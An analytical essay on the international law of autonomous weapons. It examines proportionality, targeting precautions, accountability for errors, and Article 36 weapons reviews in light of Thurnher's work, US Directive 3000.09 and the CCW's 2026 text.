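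Opponents object that nobody can make this judgement in advance. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data". *Double Elevation*, a philosophical critique of military AI, defends a law of war "irreducible to algorithm" that leaves room for "situated judgement". On this view, "excessive" is a conclusion that someone reaches when faced with a particular street and the people in it, not a quantity that anyone can look up or fix beforehand. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell, whom Thurnher quotes in his notes to *Means and Methods of the Future*, concludes that a human must make the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact".

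Thurnher replies that people still make such judgements when a weapon is autonomous, but at a different time. In his 2015 chapter, he predicts that they will have to make many important targeting decisions earlier and further from the front. As Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, people exercise judgement when they set the system's limits, and a commander does so again when he orders it into a particular battle. The software then only has to check whether an attack would exceed those limits, much as a soldier checks the rules of engagement, and stop if it would, without weighing lives against military advantage.

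This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous attacks can never be proportionate. Armies already accept some delay between judgement and impact when they launch cruise missiles at targets up to 2,000 miles away. But the people who launch a cruise missile know what it will hit, whereas the commander of an autonomous system approves a range of possible attacks without knowing which will happen. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the decision to use the system generally becomes less reasonable the more time passes after the last human input, because daily life in the target area may change.

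Fixed limits also allow civilian deaths to add up. Suppose, in another invented example, that a group of drones is allowed to cause one civilian death per tank and destroys thirty tanks. It could kill thirty civilians without exceeding its limit. Those deaths might still be excessive for the operation as a whole, so commanders would also need a cap for the entire mission.

Article 57 also obliges attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm will be excessive. If nobody is watching and the software does not track relevant facts, such as a column of refugees on the road, the excessive harm will not become apparent. An army that operated this way would comply only by preventing the duty from arising. That is a strong reason to keep missions short and to maintain a working link to the operator wherever civilians might appear. The objection has little force in an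 empty desert, where there is no civilian harm to weigh.

### Precautions

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, but several of its specific duties apply only as far as is "feasible". Thurnher takes "feasible" to mean practically possible given all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. He discusses the duties to verify the target and to choose the least harmful means.

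Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Thurnher expects that an autonomous system will sometimes do this more precisely than a person, and that at other times the force will have to add sensors. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a surveillance drone that flies ahead to narrow down where the enemy is. An army could skip this flight only if it were not feasible, for instance because the drone would be at too much risk or was needed more for other operations. The army must also switch on the sensors it has, so a system that can tell airliners from military aircraft may not fly with that function off where there might be airliners.

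On the earlier numbers, if scouting let the army release its system only where 80 of 100 contacts were military, civilians would make up about 0.5% of its engagements instead of 29%, with no improvement in the system itself.

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Thurnher infers that this rule may sometimes preclude the use of an autonomous system because another weapon would protect civilians better. In endnote 27, he adds that the law may sometimes require an autonomous system, when its use is feasible and would protect civilians better. The duty covers only weapons that an army has available, so it does not oblige any state to buy autonomous ones.

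Endnote 27 gives legal support to the argument in "Out of the Loop" that a ban might deprive armies of less harmful weapons. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) notes that supporters still argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians in this way.

Wood gives a hypothetical case of this kind. An enemy command centre stands in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. Proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and might damage the offices. The attacker also has a small armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less so. It would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it might mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and that using the bomb instead would be illegal.

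One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and so attacks nobody in the legal sense. The person who launches it directs it at a command centre, as he would the bomb, which distinguishes even less between civilians and combatants.

The comparison of deaths is hard to dismiss, but the legal reply depends on treating the building as the only target. The drone's software chooses among people, and if each person is a target, the attacker must do everything feasible to verify each one. Wood's reasoning would also seem to excuse a drone that searched for people street by street, if a whole district were treated as the target instead of the building. Article 51(5)(a) limits this somewhat, since it forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Wood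 also compares the drone only with a bomb. If an operator could confirm each person over a video link before the drone fired, without endangering the mission, the attacker would have to use that method instead under the logic of endnote 27. The treaty that the ICRC wants would prohibit Wood's drone because it targets people.

### Who decides, and who answers for errors

Thurnher ends his discussion of precautions by asking how autonomous systems "will reasonably make this value judgment", which he calls possibly one of the biggest challenges. He assumes the machine must make that judgement. "Out of the Loop" gives a better answer, that people will go on making it unless AI changes radically. The treaty's text supports this, because Article 57 assigns its duties on targets and weapons to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and better software does not transfer those duties to the weapon.

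People should therefore answer for errors. The Insight does not discuss this, but Thurnher did in a book chapter the following year. Schmitt and Thurnher set out who would be liable. Someone who programs a system to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who releases a system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a place where they mix commits the crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who orders such an attack also commits the crime, and a commander who knows of it beforehand and does nothing is liable too. Designers are liable only if they built the system to commit a crime.

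In all these cases somebody has done something plainly wrong. Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander's system makes a mistake that nobody foresaw. Criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out, and these are difficult to prove when software that learns behaves unpredictably. The post cites legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that more complex systems are more likely to behave in unforeseen ways. Wood's claim that a drone's actions trace back to the person who launched it does not help much here because it depends on the drone being predictable.

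Part of this gap predates autonomous weapons. A human gunner who makes an honest and reasonable mistake also commits no crime, and the state still bears responsibility, as Thurnher pointed out in 2012. But armies may have less reason to avoid unpredictable autonomous weapons if unpredictability excuses everyone involved. Courts could close much of the gap by treating it as reckless to release a weapon among civilians without understanding how it behaves. This is compatible with the campaigners' position. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful responsibility requires "meaningful human control", and that users' practical understanding of a system is a key part of such control.

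### Human judgement and control in the 2026 text

The CCW's governmental experts addressed the same matter in their September text. ThePrint reported that a draft discussed that March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way to ensure compliance with humanitarian law. According to the chair's summary in an automatic United Nations transcript, the adopted text still requires control and human judgement and also specifies how people are to exercise them.

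States already disagree about what this demands. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said the references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. It added that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has authorised beforehand. The following week, Russia called human control an important element in compliance but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria said humans must always remain in control.

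Turkey's reading resembles that of Schmitt and Thurnher. Under it, a commander who sets the area, the duration, the kinds of target and the limit on civilian harm, and who has good reason to trust the result, would have exercised control before launch. O'Connell's standard would require a human decision at or near the moment of impact. The chair's explanation of the definition shows why the difference can matter. He said that personnel who identify a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they specify only a class of targets, the system still determines which objects to attack and meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

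## Legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36

Someone must find out how an autonomous weapon behaves before a commander can rely on it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I makes that inquiry a legal duty. A party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Means of warfare are weapons and weapon systems, and methods are the ways armed forces use them. The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it builds.

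Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. The reviewers are usually government lawyers, who depend on engineers, doctors and weapons testers for the facts. No international body checks their work, and a state that finds its own weapon lawful does not have to publish its reasons. Critics can therefore fairly object when governments offer legal reviews as a safeguard, because outsiders cannot tell whether a review was thorough.

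Thurnher describes the review as the way a state verifies that its weapon satisfies the two rules of weapons law. Reviewers also check whether any other specific provision prohibits the weapon, such as the treaty ban on blinding lasers. For the timing, he relies on American policy, which calls for one review early in development and another just before fielding. He adds that a state must review a fielded system again if it significantly modifies the system.

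Article 36 does not specify how many reviews a state must conduct, but its list of stages begins with study, so a state that waits until a weapon is ready for fielding has started too late. Early review is also practical because engineers can still change a drone's sensors if lawyers find at the design stage that it cannot recognise a white flag. After an army has bought ten thousand of these drones, everyone involved will have a reason to find them lawful.

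### Does custom require reviews?

Most states have joined the Protocol and must review new weapons under it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined, so any general duty on them to conduct reviews would have to come from customary international law. Thurnher holds that customary law requires all states to review new weapons.

Thurnher's authority, in endnote 17, is the then-unpublished Tallinn Manual, a study of the law of cyber warfare by a group of experts, with Schmitt as general editor. Rule 48 of the manual, as published in 2013, sets out two duties. All states must ensure that the cyber weapons they acquire or use comply with the law that binds them, but only parties to Additional Protocol I must make the determination that Article 36 describes. This is weaker support than Thurnher's sentence suggests, because a state might ensure compliance without a formal review.

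The same endnote appears to cite the wrong article of the Protocol for the duty to review methods of warfare. It cites Article 48, which is the basic rule on distinction. Thurnher presumably meant Article 36, which he cites correctly one note earlier, and took the number from the manual's Rule 48.

Thurnher accepts that customary law does not require states to review new *methods* of warfare. A state outside Additional Protocol I might review a drone that hunts alone, then later release two hundred of the same drones to hunt as a group. If the group counts only as a new method, customary law would not require a second review even on Thurnher's view, although the drones may behave very differently together.

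According to the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews, the requirement "arguably" applies to all states, because no state may use unlawful weapons and a state cannot avoid them without checking. Reviewing weapons is sensible, but this argument does not quite establish a separate duty to do so. A state that never reviewed its weapons, but by luck fielded only lawful ones, would not have broken any rule against unlawful weapons.

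In *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2018), the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja doubted that customary international law requires states to review new weapons. Published counts have usually found about twenty states or fewer with a review procedure, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. The true number may be higher, since states can review weapons in secret, but secret reviews are weak evidence of a custom.

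American review practice is the most extensive of any state outside the Protocol, but it is ambiguous evidence of a customary duty, because a government can follow its own policy without accepting a legal obligation. The United States began reviewing its weapons in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual describes the reviews as the department's own policy and practice. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published version of Directive 3000.09, bases its legal review requirement on other internal directives and cites neither Article 36 nor custom.

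Thurnher's claim is therefore probably too strong. It also makes it harder to accept his general statement that the United States appears to recognise the provisions he discusses as custom unless he says otherwise. The more defensible position is that states outside the Protocol must somehow make sure their weapons are lawful, and that a formal review is the obvious way to do so.

### Should a review cover targeting?

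A more serious objection to Thurnher's scheme is that the review may not cover how an autonomous weapon selects targets. With a rifle, lawyers review the weapon under weapons law, and a soldier later decides whom to shoot under targeting law. An autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's work. If reviewers ask only whether it could be aimed at a target somewhere and whether its warhead is lawful, they may approve it because it could be used lawfully in an empty desert, without examining how it responds to a mechanic standing beside a tank.

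Thurnher leaves targeting law to a separate, later examination, but does not specify who should carry it out, or with what evidence.

The wording of Article 36 favours a broader review because it refers to prohibitions in "this Protocol", which includes the articles on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The states that negotiated it agreed that reviewers should consider a weapon's normal, expected use and did not have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. This limit keeps most targeting questions out of the review of a rifle. But an autonomous weapon chooses targets as part of its normal use, so the limit gives no reason to exclude those choices from its review.

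Some lawyers have proposed that reviewers test whether a system can comply with targeting law in the conditions where the state intends to use it. William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer who wrote a textbook on weapons law, has made a similar argument. To assess distinction, reviewers would need error rates for each kind of target and setting, including difficult cases such as wounded soldiers. To assess proportionality, they could check that the system stays within the limit people have set on civilian harm. They could also stage a change during a mock attack, such as a bus driving into view, and see whether the system stops.

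An Article 36 review of an autonomous weapon would usually set conditions on its use rather than simply approve or reject it. For example, the lawyers might approve a system only for use against warships, far from shipping lanes, and for no more than two hours after launch.

Defenders of the narrower review reply that commanders are responsible for lawful use. A Pentagon official took this position in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in the summer of 2026, placing responsibility on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This argument has considerable merit. A lawyer in the capital cannot know in advance what military advantage destroying a particular bridge will bring, and a certificate that seemed to settle the matter might encourage commanders to stop thinking about it.

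However, the commander may still need a review to inform his judgement, even if, as the reply shows, it cannot replace that judgement. An officer at the front cannot run thousands of test images through a drone's software, so he will depend on earlier measurements. If the reviewers never measured the drone's performance in cities, the commander will be responsible for deciding whether to use it there without the information he needs.

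The US Department of Defense examines much of what the critics want examined, but it does so through a policy approval that it can waive. Under its 2023 directive, most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the way it is meant to be used account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they must verify that operators and commanders have been trained to understand the limits of the system's autonomy. These are largely targeting matters, but the directive makes them part of the policy approval, which is conducted alongside the legal review.

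### A system that moves to a city and then learns

The disagreement about scope becomes more practical when a weapon changes. Suppose a state builds a drone that recognises armoured vehicles. In desert trials it mistakes 2 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles for armour, and the reviewers approve it for desert use as long as the figure stays below 5. (The numbers here are invented.)

The army then sends the drone to a city without altering it. The drone needs a new review, although a literal reading of Thurnher's account would not require one, because nobody has modified the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher's own test of an indiscriminate weapon depends on its intended use, which has changed. The desert trials included no refuse lorries or mobile cranes, so the figure of 2 in 1,000 is no guide to how the drone will perform in the city. The reviewers must therefore reassess whether anyone can aim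 it reliably there, and under what limits. They need not reconsider unnecessary suffering, because the same warhead wounds a soldier in the same way in a city as in the desert.

In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense lists a substantially different operating environment among the reasons for a new senior approval, but the provision refers to "modified versions" and variants of approved systems, and the desert drone is neither. Other provisions fill most of the gap. Commanders must use a system consistently with its testing and approval, and the armed service that owns it must watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. A commander who sent the unmodified desert drone into a city would therefore be acting outside its approval.

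Trials in the city now show 60 errors per 1,000 civilian vehicles, so engineers retrain the software on pictures of urban traffic, and the city figure falls to 4. But retraining can change how a model classifies any image, and in the desert its errors rise from 2 to 9. The new version would meet the reviewers' old limit in the city but fail it in the desert, where they had already approved the drone, and they would miss this failure if they tested the new version only in the city.

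Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which repeat the old trials on the new version. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required regression testing after any change to a system's software. The 2023 version requires tests to confirm that changes have not degraded "critical safety features". Reviewers of the retrained drone still don't need to re-examine the warhead, but they need new test results from both places and may have to set new limits for each. They should also check the operators' instructions, because crews who knew the old version's weaknesses may trust the new one where it is unreliable.

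Thurnher gives no test for when a modification is significant. A reasonable test is whether the change could affect what the weapon attacks or how often it errs. This is a better guide than the amount of altered code, since a small change to one threshold can make a weapon fire far more readily. Under this test, retraining a target-recognition program would almost always require another review, while a new battery usually would not, unless it extended the weapon's range enough to reach a town.

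Sometimes the only change to a weapon is the removal of a step. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Noah Tan, describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If an army removed that step, the aircraft and warhead would stay the same, but a review that had relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes would then be of little use. The 2023 directive clearly covers this case, because it requires senior approval for an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one.

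A weapon that kept learning during missions would be even harder to review because it would have no fixed version. The simplest solution is to freeze the software before each mission, collect data in the field, and retrain and retest at base. A state could instead approve learning within narrow bounds, but its reviewers would need evidence that the bounds hold, which requires more than good trial results for one version.

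The speed of legal review is a problem even when a weapon's software does not change itself after fielding. Before fielding, the Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram a system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous weapon. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, a review that takes months will leave soldiers with software known to be out of date. Automated tests would shorten the delay, provided that a lawyer still reviewed the results and could refuse the update.

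### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The 2012 Department of Defense directive that Thurnher described required a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the conditions for senior approval, with the express exception of the legal review. Amendments in 2017 only updated titles and references.

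The Pentagon replaced the directive on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, called this the first major update since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered that the new version did not radically change the policy or adequately address the legal and ethical risks.

For legal reviews, that description is mostly accurate. The 2023 version keeps both stages and adds a list of changes that require a new senior approval for an approved system, including new algorithms, missions and sets of targets. But the sentence on waivers no longer makes an exception for the legal review. Read alone, that sentence would allow the deputy secretary to waive the review in an emergency.

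The omission probably matters less than it seems. The waiver covers only the conditions for senior approval, and a separate paragraph of the Department of Defense's directive requires the military departments to ensure that legal reviews take place. The waiver could, however, remove the requirement that senior officials confirm a completed review before they approve a weapon, which is when a missing review would be discovered.

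The same paragraph of the directive covers weapons that need no senior approval, such as supervised guns that defend a base against incoming missiles. Mines and autonomous cyber capabilities fall outside the directive, so any legal review of them depends on the Pentagon's more general rules.

A provision of Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 concerns notification of waivers under the directive. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the provision amends the previous year's act to include legal reviews in the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

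On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reassessments after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that operate lawfully. It does not mention legal reviews of weapons.

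As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the 2023 version. Nobody outside the government can say how an update would affect legal reviews.

Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS he worried about the Pentagon moving too fast, and he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into the revision. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the central role of human judgement into law. The Senate's defence bill that summer would have written some of the directive's testing rules into law.

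Legal reviews exist to catch unlawful weapons, including those that reliably hit what their makers intended. Horowitz is probably right that armies dislike weapons that fail, but that gives them no reason to reject an unlawful weapon that works. It is uncertain whether customary international law obliges the United States to conduct reviews. If it does not, their survival depends on Congress and on a policy that the Pentagon must now reconsider every year.

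### Reviews and the CCW text

One of the 2019 guiding principles from the CCW's governmental experts repeats most of Article 36, but it begins with the words "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". Parties to the Protocol must therefore still conduct reviews, while a state outside it can argue that it has no such obligation.

The experts' text of September 2026 has the same limitation. It is not binding, so anything it says about legal reviews does not change Article 36, and Turkey's reservations make it weak evidence of a customary duty to conduct them. But if a binding CCW protocol required reviews and the United States joined it, the United States would have a treaty duty to conduct them for the first time, whether or not customary law also requires them.

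The September text may still influence what reviewers examine, because its broad definition could bring even a separate sensor under review, as Sari warned. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, goes further and treats the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. Reviewing only the drone would then be too narrow, because the decision about what to strike might come from a server hundreds of miles away. Reviewers would have to test the whole network as the army meant to use it, and test it again when somebody connected a new sensor or replaced the server's software.
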